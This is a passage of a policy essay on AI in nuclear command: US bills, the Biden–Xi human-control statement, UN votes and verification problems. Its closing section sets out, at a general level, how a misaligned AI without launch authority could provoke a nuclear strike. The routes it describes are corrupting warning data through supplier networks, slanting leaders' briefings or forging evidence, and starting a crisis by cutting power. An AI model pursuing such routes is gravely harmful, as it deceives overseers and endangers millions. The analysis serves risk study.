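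Waivers are another common weakness in defence laws. The Pentagon can waive its own review process for autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires it to tell Congress within 30 days and give its reasons in an unclassified notice, which may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address this waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The nuclear bans in the Slotkin and Coons–Reed bills have no waiver. The Coons–Reed bill allows exceptions, but only if Congress passes a later statute, which the public would probably notice.

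Every ban is harder to enforce because the Pentagon keeps its nuclear plans and the details of its warning systems secret. Journalists and most outside experts could not tell whether a program had chosen a target. Enforcement would depend on a few members of Congress, their staff and inspectors with the right clearances, who would need records of what each program produced and what people changed afterwards. Gillibrand's bill requires logs for high-consequence AI, and the committee's text requires records of how autonomous weapons select targets.

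The 2026 bans apply to the Department of Defense or its secretary and do not mention the president. Congress controls military spending and makes rules for the armed forces, but the president is commander in chief. A president who had approved automatic responses in advance could claim to have already made the launch decision, and could also argue that Congress has no power to dictate how a commander in chief gives orders.

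The constitutional objection seems fairly weak against a ban on machines ordering a nuclear strike, because the president could still order any strike. Such a ban restricts the president less than proposals to require a second official's consent. The objection would be stronger against a law barring the president from consulting an AI adviser, which may be one reason to regulate the advice through testing and approval instead. No court could settle the constitutional question in the minutes before a launch.

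### Critics who think the bills prohibit too little

González told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to suggest the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. He objected that Gillibrand's bill would let an under secretary approve high-consequence systems, pointing to Emil Michael, a former technology executive who strongly supports military AI. He also thought that leaving "appropriate" human judgement undefined created a loophole that could make Slotkin's bill meaningless.

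These criticisms apply more to conventional weapons than to nuclear launch, because the nuclear bans do not use the word "appropriate" and an under secretary could not approve an exception to them. González's point about approval still matters for the drafting and warning programs, because an official whose job is to speed up AI adoption may not be the best judge of whether to slow it down. Approval from someone responsible for nuclear safety would be more convincing.

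Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association defended the approval process because it makes the Pentagon explain and justify new AI tools in nuclear work. His colleague Michael Klare called the exceptions in both bills very strict, but conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote before the military uses a dangerous autonomous system than rely on waivers and reports.

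A more basic criticism is that the launch ban forbids something the Pentagon says it does not want to do. This is true for now, and the ban would probably not change any current programme, but it would guard against a later change of mind. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggest that a government losing a crisis might be tempted to automate its threats, and a statute would make that step slower and more public than if it required only a change of policy. The ban has few drawbacks, but it does not address AI's influence on the president's information.

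### Critics who fear losing useful tools

The opposite concern is that rules written now will keep the military from using tools that could make a nuclear mistake less likely, such as a filter that removes false missile tracks or a program that finds a non-nuclear option in time. The Trump administration has rejected "overly burdensome regulation" of AI, and Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" in his January memo.

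Most of the bills share at least part of this concern. Slotkin's opens by calling for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". The Coons–Reed bill would make it Pentagon policy "to maximize uses" of AI and autonomy as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo about the bill which says that human oversight and a manual override would be necessary only until AI systems reached a "reliability threshold". The bill itself makes an exception for weapons that the secretary finds safer and more reliable without constant supervision, unless a congressional defence committee objects. Neither the threshold nor the exception affects the nuclear ban.

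The launch ban restricts almost no useful tools, since AI that filters warning data does not decide to launch. Gillibrand's targeting ban could restrict more, because a program that spots mobile missile launchers in satellite images might count as selecting targets, and planners might stop using it as a precaution. Her bill protects the use of AI for cybersecurity, so the military could still use it to defend nuclear networks. A clearer rule might let AI find and describe possible targets but require people to choose among them using the original evidence.

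Delay is also a reasonable worry with the approval process, but less so in nuclear work than elsewhere. Fifteen days' notice to Congress is short compared with the years planners spend on a strike option, and the bill allows notice after deployment in an emergency. The testing could take much longer, but that delay is worth accepting for a program that helps a president determine whether the country is under attack.

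Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them as the technology changed. This makes sense for rules on testing methods, but it would suit the launch ban badly because the ban would lapse if Congress were late or distracted.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, independent experts examine how nuclear weapons and NC3 could fail, including through accidents, false warnings and unauthorised use, and recommend repairs. Unlike a ban, the review does not forbid one kind of system. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s, and the coded controls on submarine missiles came into use a few years later.

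Congress ordered a new independent review in the NDAA for fiscal 2022. That law predates ChatGPT by almost a year, so Congress could not have had today's language models in mind. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new fail-safe reviews because AI was spreading into nuclear systems.

A review could examine the programs that the bills allow without Congress deciding in advance which uses of AI are too dangerous. For the warning program, reviewers could ask whether officers still receive each sensor's data separately and whether the same model also drafts the president's options. They could also feed the program a false attack and time how long the staff take to notice. For the drafting program, they could check whether "don't launch" stays on the list of options when the program shortens it.

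However, reviewers can only recommend changes, and much of their work has to stay secret. A review can also go out of date quickly. Under the Coons–Reed bill, an official check of an AI system would remain valid for three years, but AI companies release new models many times a year. The bill also calls for further testing after significant changes. A fail-safe review would need the same rule, so that replacing the model in a warning program would trigger a new review.

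The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's list of the main nuclear provisions in the Senate's 2027 bill includes a briefing on the Pentagon's efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China, but no new fail-safe review.

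## The 2024 US–China statement and other international pledges

American law restrains only the American government. The other eight nuclear-armed states must also keep to human-only launch authority for it to protect the whole world, and most of them have offered no more than a political promise. The American and Chinese presidents made the best-known promise when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024.

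### What Biden and Xi agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping talked two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

Kimball reports that both governments' published accounts of the meeting included these two statements. Chinese descriptions of the agreement have since become broader. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a consensus that nuclear weapons must always be under human control. Taken literally, that would cover storing, moving and aiming the weapons as well as using them. A November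 2025 Chinese government white paper, quoted by the Arms Control Association, calls for human control of all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". That wording concerns machines or officers acting without permission, and has little bearing on whether the leader who gives permission is well informed.

The idea had American and British support before China endorsed it. In January 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that the main nuclear states declare that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Britain made such a promise in June 2022 and urged other nuclear states to do the same. The United States and China began cooperating on AI risks after Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI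 at the United Nations. The two presidents agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear use in November 2024.

China had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). It was probably easy for China to make because it did not require China to disclose anything about its forces, and Chinese diplomats object to uniform standards of nuclear openness. It also matched existing practice. According to AI Frontiers, under China's "Chairman Responsibility System" only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi, can order a launch. The two leaders agreed on the statement even though Xi criticised American export controls on advanced chips at the same meeting.

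### What the sentence covers

The presidents affirmed a "need", which is weaker than promising to act. The word "maintain" implies that human control already exists, so neither country had to change anything or admit that its control was incomplete.

The two governments have not agreed on what "human control" means. It could mean that a president studies the evidence and then decides, or that a president approved a set of automatic responses years earlier. A Chinese or American version of Perimeter, with a few duty officers in a bunker, might well count as human control.

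The phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is narrower still. Of the four imagined systems used earlier to compare American laws, the sentence rules out only the launch system and allows the targeting, drafting and warning programs. It also allows software that advises a government to put its forces on alert, send out its mobile missiles or make a nuclear threat, although any of these steps could push the other side towards launching.

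The sentence itself does not mention AI, so it also covers a launch system that uses only ordinary software. In this respect its wording is better than that of some American bills.

The Lima statement also has no inspections, reporting or penalties. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was not a formal agreement, and either country could abandon it without telling anyone. Four days before the meeting, the Arms Control Association warned that none of the main international efforts on military AI dealt adequately with decision-support systems, and the Lima statement did not do so either.

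### Promises by the other nuclear-armed states

The joint promise that the United States, Britain and France made in August 2022 is stronger because it covers "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. It appeared in a paper for that year's review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT).

The United States changed its wording slightly in May 2026. The 2022 text requires human control and involvement in "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. In the 2026 text, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decision in all cases. One person somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 wording, whereas the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step. This may just be loose drafting, but a lawyer could use it to argue for the weaker requirement.

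Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that human control was an important constraint on weapons with AI. It also opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". Kimball quotes a further line that calls this approach "an immutable constant". This describes current practice, and "a decisive role" does not rule out one for machines too. That may be why the Arms Control Association counts a Russian pledge, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made none.

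India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan has also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the 2022 wording on informing and executing decisions.

The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it would be hard for it to make a pledge about who would decide to use them. That reason does not apply to North Korea, which publicizes its arsenal.

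| State | Promise | Covers warning and advice? | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decision | Yes, loosely | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Yes | Against |
| France | Same as the United Kingdom | Yes | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement has "a decisive role" | Unclear | Against |
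| China | Human control over the decision to use | No | Abstained |
| India | Decisions stay under human control | Unclear | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on use, and endorsed the 2024 blueprint | Yes, through the blueprint | Abstained |
| Israel | None known | No | Against |
| North Korea | None known | No | Against |

### Why the nuclear states did not back the UN resolution

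In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they ensure this, and to declare that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly also took note of the Lima statement and called for similar explicit declarations.

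The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to a United Nations press release, the only opponents without nuclear weapons were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, although seven of them had already endorsed some form of the principle or did so within months.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made also on behalf of Britain and the United States, says that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeats the three governments' 2022 promise. Their complaint had some basis, since the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but none for nuclear command, such as fewer false alarms. Australia and Switzerland made much the same criticism but voted for the resolution anyway.

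Russia called the resolution premature. Its delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that countries had no shared understanding of AI or of human control, and that any commitment made without one would be open to different interpretations. He wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The point about definitions is fair, but Russia's report to the NPT conference a few months later relied on equally undefined terms.

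India said that humans would make its nuclear decisions, but that AI might improve nuclear command and countries should not stigmatise a whole technology (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). China's reasons for abstaining resembled those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singaporean university. Pakistan objected that the text left out nuclear risks from AI outside the command system and ignored differences in how much states disclose. The first objection is reasonable. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also examines conventional weapons that use AI, which could threaten another country's nuclear forces without any change to its command system.

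The official reasons may not be the only ones. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour, even in a resolution that is not legally binding. The resolution's scope supports this reading. A promise about the launch decision is easy for them to make, but committing to human oversight of the entire command system and publishing policies to explain it would invite questions about warning software and targeting. The Trump administration also dislikes UN involvement in principle. When it voted against a separate resolution on military AI, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

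Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear states, and that those states had refused to support it anyway. The resolution did put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

### The 2026 conference and the Trump–Xi meetings

The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Kimball says the five recognised nuclear powers removed every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft vaguely called on them to hold "constructive dialogue". The most useful results for human control were therefore the American and Russian statements in their national reports, which each government wrote alone.

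The first draft of an American declaration on military AI, in 2023, included the 2022 promise about nuclear weapons, but the published version left it out. In 2026, the United States and China both declined to join a separate declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China suggested AI as an area for cooperation, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks had followed by early May 2026. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons at his next meeting with Xi, in Beijing later that month. Xiao and colleagues report that the two presidents agreed at that meeting to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Each country has restated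 the principle of human control separately and in its own words, but the Arms Control Association's list of pledges, last reviewed in July, includes no joint restatement of the Lima sentence by Trump and Xi.

### Why compliance is so hard to check

Arms control has worked best with things that people can count or detect from far away. Kimball proposes freezing the number of long-range nuclear launchers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has about 550, including empty silos. Each country could use satellites to check the others' silos. The treaty that bans nuclear tests has not entered into force, but its worldwide monitoring system can already detect explosions.

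A human approval step in a computer program leaves no such trace. A programmer can remove it by changing a few lines of code, and the bunker, the missile and the officers will look the same from outside.

If a country did let foreign inspectors examine its launch software, they could record a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the program's code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code. A matching fingerprint a year later would show that the file was the same, but not that the command centre was running it or that nobody had connected a second computer to the same communications line.

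Testing the program would not settle the matter either. Suppose it has a hidden automatic mode that switches on in one simulated crisis out of a million, and inspectors run 10,000 simulations. The chance that they see it even once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If the automatic mode needs a long secret code, they would practically never find it by testing.

Secrecy makes these pledges even harder to verify, and honest governments have good reasons for it. An inspector who learns how a warning system recognises a missile also learns how to fool it, and one who learns how a launch order reaches a submarine might find out how to block it. A refusal to allow inspections is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.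 Lin includes the difficulty of verification among his five principles for using AI in this field.

Even with full access to the code, inspectors could confirm that a president has to approve every launch but not whether the president would have any source of information besides AI, which is the more important question. A government could also be wrong about its own systems. If an outside supplier adds an AI feature to a program that summarises intelligence, the officials who sign a declaration of compliance may never hear about it.

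Kimball wants early-warning algorithms to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Visiting inspectors can check for a missing cable or a mechanical key more easily than for a hidden software function, but they would see only the sites the host chose to show them. Countries can also learn something from spies, defectors and military exercises, although American intelligence tracked the 1984 test of Perimeter apparently without understanding what it had seen.

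There is little support for work on verification. In 2025 Russia and the United States both opposed a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, a much more familiar problem than verifying software. Russia objected to designing verification methods before there was a treaty to verify, and the United States objected mainly to the cost. For now, any agreement on AI in nuclear command has to be useful even if nobody can fully verify compliance.

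### Agreed lists of functions

In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, published two features on AI in nuclear operations. One was about reducing the risks of integrating AI, and the other, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argued that states need cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

One approach is to list what AI may and may not do. In one of the Tsinghua essays, Sun Chenghao suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risks of each, and agreeing on red lines. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks both countries should also consider its benefits. Kimball would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates automated retaliation highly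 risky and says states should avoid it.

A list based on these proposals might look like this:

| Function | Possible rule | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a launch order | Ban | The president approved the response in advance |
| Choosing nuclear targets | Ban | Software scores the targets and an officer accepts the top 50 |
| Drafting strike options | Allow if people can see what the software left out | There is no time to look |
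| Assessing a warning | Allow if officers also see each sensor's data | The same AI model processes every sensor |
| Defending networks against hackers | Allow | The software can cut off a communications link |

The main objection is that negotiators could spend years on the hard cases, particularly since Russia rejects most of the existing vocabulary. A list could also do harm by making everything in the "allow" rows look approved, and it would not make hidden software easier to find.

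A short list would avoid some of these problems. The nuclear states could begin with the first row, where their promises already mostly agree, and specify that approval given before an attack does not count as a human decision. This would close the largest loophole in the Lima sentence. It might be awkward for Russia, if Perimeter still works much as it used to, and for Britain, whose prime ministers write their instructions to submarine commanders in advance. Negotiators could accommodate Britain by accepting advance instructions that a human commander is free to refuse.

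### Exchanges on testing

The Brookings proposal calls for a dialogue between the United States and China that is explicitly not a negotiation. Each side would explain how it identifies, tests for and reduces specific AI risks that both recognise. They would update each other regularly and might promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. CNAS similarly wants experts from the two governments to discuss AI in nuclear operations at the working level.

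The United States and China would both gain from working together on how to test warning software, even though they are rivals. If better testing prevents a false alarm in China's warning system, Americans are safer, and the same is true in reverse. Neither country would have to show the other its code. They could start with the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, which are already public, and compare how a warning program should be tested against similar events. Each could then run similar tests at home and decide how much to disclose.

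One serious objection is that governments would probably share only their successes, because a description of a system's failures is useful to an enemy. Another is that better tests could give commanders enough confidence to rely on AI more heavily, which might leave them less prepared for an event nobody thought to test.

Sun is cautious for a different reason. He says deeper cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons is hard for now because trust is low and verification is difficult. He would rather strengthen the existing principle than rush into substantive military talks, and he suggests leaving the details to unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of such meetings since October 2019 and have worked on shared definitions of AI terms. These meetings can prepare for official talks, but the participants do not operate warning systems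 and cannot make commitments for the people who do.

### Parallel national declarations

States could also publish their own rules without negotiating a common text. The UN resolution calls for this. Kimball goes further, proposing that nuclear-armed states regularly report their use of AI in nuclear command to a standing group of government experts.

The existing declarations are hard to compare because every government chose its own words. They would be more useful if all the governments answered the same questions, for example:

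- Can any system send a launch order on the basis of approval given before an attack?
- Does software choose or rank nuclear targets?
- Can officers see the data from each warning sensor separately?
- Who has to approve a new AI model before nuclear planners use it?

A government can lie or give an answer too vague to mean anything. It can also change its policy the next day, and Kimball considers changeable national policies inadequate on their own. Pakistan's point about disclosure also applies, since a country with a small arsenal may depend on secrecy to protect it.

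A declaration can still have an effect inside the country that makes it. Someone has to find out what the software does before a minister can sign the declaration, and that may be the first time anyone has asked. Officers and engineers who later object to a new system can cite their government's public statement. This works much better in countries where officials can object without ruining their careers.

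### Longer decision times

Kimball's remaining proposal, which is less about AI, is for nuclear-armed states to give up postures that depend on prompt retaliation, so that leaders have longer to decide.

Longer decision times would reduce the danger even if some states cheated on their promises about AI. Other countries might also be able to observe physical steps that lengthen decision times, such as removing warheads from missiles, though they could not see a new policy on when to launch.

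Military planners object that missiles in fixed silos might not survive an attack if the president waits. If a country had removed its warheads, putting them back during a crisis might make it appear to be preparing to strike, and its rival would then hurry to do the same. Congress also forbids the United States from lowering the alert level of its land-based missiles.

A US president could avoid most of this by deciding privately not to launch on warning and relying on submarines to retaliate. That would require no treaty, inspections or changes to the missiles. However, Americans would benefit at least as much if Moscow made a similar decision, and they would have no way of knowing whether it had.

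### Is the pledge cheap talk?

Sceptics say that the Lima statement forbids something no government wanted to do. AI Frontiers quotes a study that concluded AI was unlikely to have a material impact on nuclear command and control. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have cancelled a system because of the statement. An article in War on the Rocks says it is "too early to take a victory lap", since preventing AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch.

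Some people have wanted automated launch. Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic trigger, and two American deterrence specialists proposed an AI system for retaliation in 2019. In *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, two arms control specialists discuss why the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. A state that promised in peacetime to keep humans in control of launch could also find that promise harder to keep if it were losing a war.

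Supporters see the statement as a norm that other states can adopt and extend. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step. Sun suggests that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, take it to the United Nations, and eventually apply it to other strategic weapons. Shanahan cites the Lima statement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launch decisions.

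The UN General Assembly cited the Lima statement within about a year. India and Russia made their clearest statements on human control of nuclear launch in 2026, and the Trump administration kept the American promise while abandoning much of Biden's AI policy. It is hard to tell how much the Lima statement contributed to these developments, because the American, British and French promises came before it, and India and Russia might have said the same thing without it.

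Between 2024 and 2026, more states accepted that a human should make the final decision, but they did not agree on any limits on AI in warning, targeting or advice. According to ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis, rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons also limit the UN resolution.

The pledge is worth keeping, even though the sceptics are right about what it does today, because it requires almost nothing of the states that made it and would make a later decision to automate harder to defend. Whether it becomes more than that depends largely on the new US–Chinese dialogue on AI. An agreement to compare tests for false alarms would be modest, but it would be the first to deal with the information a president receives before deciding whether to launch.

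## How an AI without launch authority could still cause a nuclear strike

Even if every nuclear-armed state kept its promise of human control, a misaligned AI might still cause a nuclear strike. Without launch codes or a connection to the weapons, it would need a person with launch authority to give the order. *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, a 2018 paper from the research organisation RAND, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling the weapons.

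In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. An AI that never holds launch authority has three possible ways to cause a nuclear strike. It could feed false information to warning systems or leaders, influence officials and the public over a longer period, or do damage outside NC3 that starts a crisis between nuclear states. An AI seeking only money or computing power could set off a crisis by accident.

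### False information in warning systems and briefings

*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025), a news article, quotes at length from RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to the article, the report distinguishes "hard" disinformation, which is manipulated technical data or signals, from "soft" disinformation, which is messaging, for example about an adversary, that convinces leaders they have to strike.

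To use hard disinformation, an AI would need access to the warning system, and its false data would have to remain believable when checked against other sources. Access is probably the bigger obstacle today. The RAND report predicts that an advanced AI would reach nuclear systems through computer connections, not physically, so equipment without outside connections would be hard for it to access.

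Old equipment is safer from cyberattack only if it is also isolated, because old software is easy to attack over a network. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* warns that Anthropic's Mythos model and others like it increase the risk to critical infrastructure such as dams, reactors and electricity supplies, and notes that much of it relies on antiquated software. Modernising NC3 will probably make it less isolated, and even isolated equipment needs repairs and software updates from suppliers, whose own networks may be much easier to enter.

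In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two models, tested with their safeguards off, could compromise a well-secured simulated company network without human help. The result does not show that either model could enter an NC3 network, but it suggests that nuclear planners should not base their defences on what AI could do a year ago.

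An AI that broke into a warning system would still have to get past the kind of cross-checking between sources that ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. No hacker or AI is publicly known to have caused a false nuclear warning. Past false alarms show that bad data can reach senior commanders, but their causes were accidental. There is therefore good evidence that warning systems have weaknesses, but little evidence that an AI could exploit them.

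A misaligned AI would find it much easier to cause a nuclear strike if a government had already installed it in the decision chain. The RAND report gives such deliberate integration as the first way AI could cause nuclear use in the near future. Isolation and passwords would not stop the AI, because it would have legitimate access. The remaining barriers would be testing and separate human reports. Testing may be weak because, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, most people who build advanced models do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A subtle omission in an intelligence summary could look normal to both groups.

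An outside AI might also fool a well-meaning AI on the inside. AI Frontiers notes that developers have found it very hard to make models robust against opponents who manipulate their inputs, and gives this as one reason governments will not trust AI with a launch decision. It is an equally good reason to be careful about AI in early warning, where governments already use it.

### Influence on officials and the public

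An AI could spread soft disinformation without access to military computers. It could invent evidence of an atrocity, or persuade officials over several months that a rival was preparing to attack. It would need a way to reach people, enough time, and a conflict already serious enough to make its claims believable.

AI Frontiers reports that AI-generated material has misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. In the persuasion experiments, chatbots were also able to shift people's political opinions. But a leader has far more to lose by ordering a nuclear strike than by sharing a false picture.

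A leader can also ask intelligence agencies, generals and foreign governments, some of which would probably doubt a dramatic claim that no one else could confirm. AI Frontiers adds that political leaders are too sure of themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That is reasonable when everyone knows the adviser is an AI, but less reassuring when the leader is given a forged recording or a briefing that an AI has secretly slanted.

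A leader who knew that a video was fake might still find it hard to back down while millions of angry voters thought it was real. This could push a crisis towards conventional war, though several more decisions would have to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

Time is probably the best protection against a forgery. According to AI Frontiers, leaders tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear, and many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, before the president's advisers had time to discard them. A forgery that investigators would expose within a week could therefore do damage in the first few hours.

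Even without AI to mislead them, many Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", two Soviet advantages that did not exist. These beliefs contributed to the Cuban crisis, according to AI Frontiers. This is fairly strong evidence that false beliefs can make nuclear war more likely, but there is much less evidence that an AI could deliberately plant such a belief and sustain it until someone ordered a launch.

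### A crisis that begins outside the nuclear system

Nuclear strategists have long worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party's deliberate actions start a war between two nuclear-armed states or worsen an existing crisis. The third party is usually a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) treats an AI that answers to nobody as another plausible third party in the near term.

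An AI without launch authority could provoke a nuclear strike even if it never interfered with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Suppose two nuclear states are already close to war and the AI cuts the power across one of them. That state's government blames the other, which denies responsibility, and both put their forces on alert. The AI would need the ability to do serious damage, and the victim would have to blame the wrong culprit. Launch codes and isolated bunkers would not prevent this, because the AI would not need to get past them. The danger would be greater if the target also served nuclear forces, as many communication systems do, because an attack on it could look like preparation for a first strike.

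The main barrier is the victim's ability to find out who was responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series included an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers after a global cyberattack. In the second turn, set about a week later, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. Correct attribution emerged as one of the most important needs because it would shape how other countries responded. Because the organisers supplied the answer, the exercise cannot show how long a real investigation would take, but a week would be dangerously long for two countries with their missiles on alert.

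A simple calculation shows how an AI could raise the risk without influencing any launch decision directly. Suppose there is one serious crisis between nuclear states each decade, and each has a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one nuclear strike is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If AI incidents cause one extra crisis each decade, there are ten crises, and the chance of a nuclear strike rises to 9.6%. If investigators identify the AI in half of the extra crises soon enough to end them safely, the chance falls to about 7%. These figures are invented, but the human-only rule would hold in every crisis without changing the chances, whereas faster attribution and a working telephone line between the two governments would lower them.

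An AI would need less to provoke a crisis than to deceive a warning system, and people might then escalate the crisis to a nuclear strike themselves. However, the evidence that a crisis would lead to nuclear use is weak. States have hacked each other for years without a nuclear war, and there are many chances to stop the escalation between a blackout and a launch. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by RAND researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a similar judgement about war in general.

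### RAND's study of extinction risk

The 2025 RAND report is the most direct attempt to test whether an AI could use nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try.

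On nuclear war, they examined the deliberate use of AI in nuclear decisions, deception, and unauthorised control. They found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction. Even an AI that could fire all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would most likely leave survivors, because:

- people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all
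- the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs
- there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland

The team worried more about the other two scenarios. It could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases, and considered the mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

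The team concluded that, in any of the scenarios, an AI would fail unless it had extinction as an objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade or deceive people for long enough, and could keep running without human maintenance. But they thought that someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

This finding is much narrower than the claim that AI could not cause a nuclear war. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic. Causing a single strike also requires far less than causing extinction. The AI would not need to aim to kill anyone or be able to survive without people, and it would not need control of the launch systems if it could deceive the person who controlled them. Of the four requirements, only the ability to persuade or deceive people clearly still applies, and an AI that started a crisis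 by accident might not need even that.

The report also looked at nuclear weapons in combination with other threats. An engineered disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes hit the surviving population centres. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disagrees with the report, arguing that an AI that had taken control from humans could take as long as it liked to kill everyone who was left. If so, survivors of a nuclear war might not have the chance to recover. But an AI that already had that much control would have little reason to start a nuclear war.

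### Would a nuclear war help a hostile AI?

Today's AI depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who maintain them. The RAND team argues in its chapter on disease that the infrastructure AI relies on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. A nuclear war would have the same effect and also destroy much of the equipment directly. An AI that planned ahead and needed to keep running would therefore have a strong reason to prevent one.

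This argument is persuasive for a large nuclear war and for an AI with long-term aims. It is weaker if the AI expects only a limited strike far from its own computers, or if it pursues a short-term goal and pays no attention to what happens afterwards. It does not apply to a war the AI causes by accident. It will also weaken if robots do more of the work in power stations and factories.

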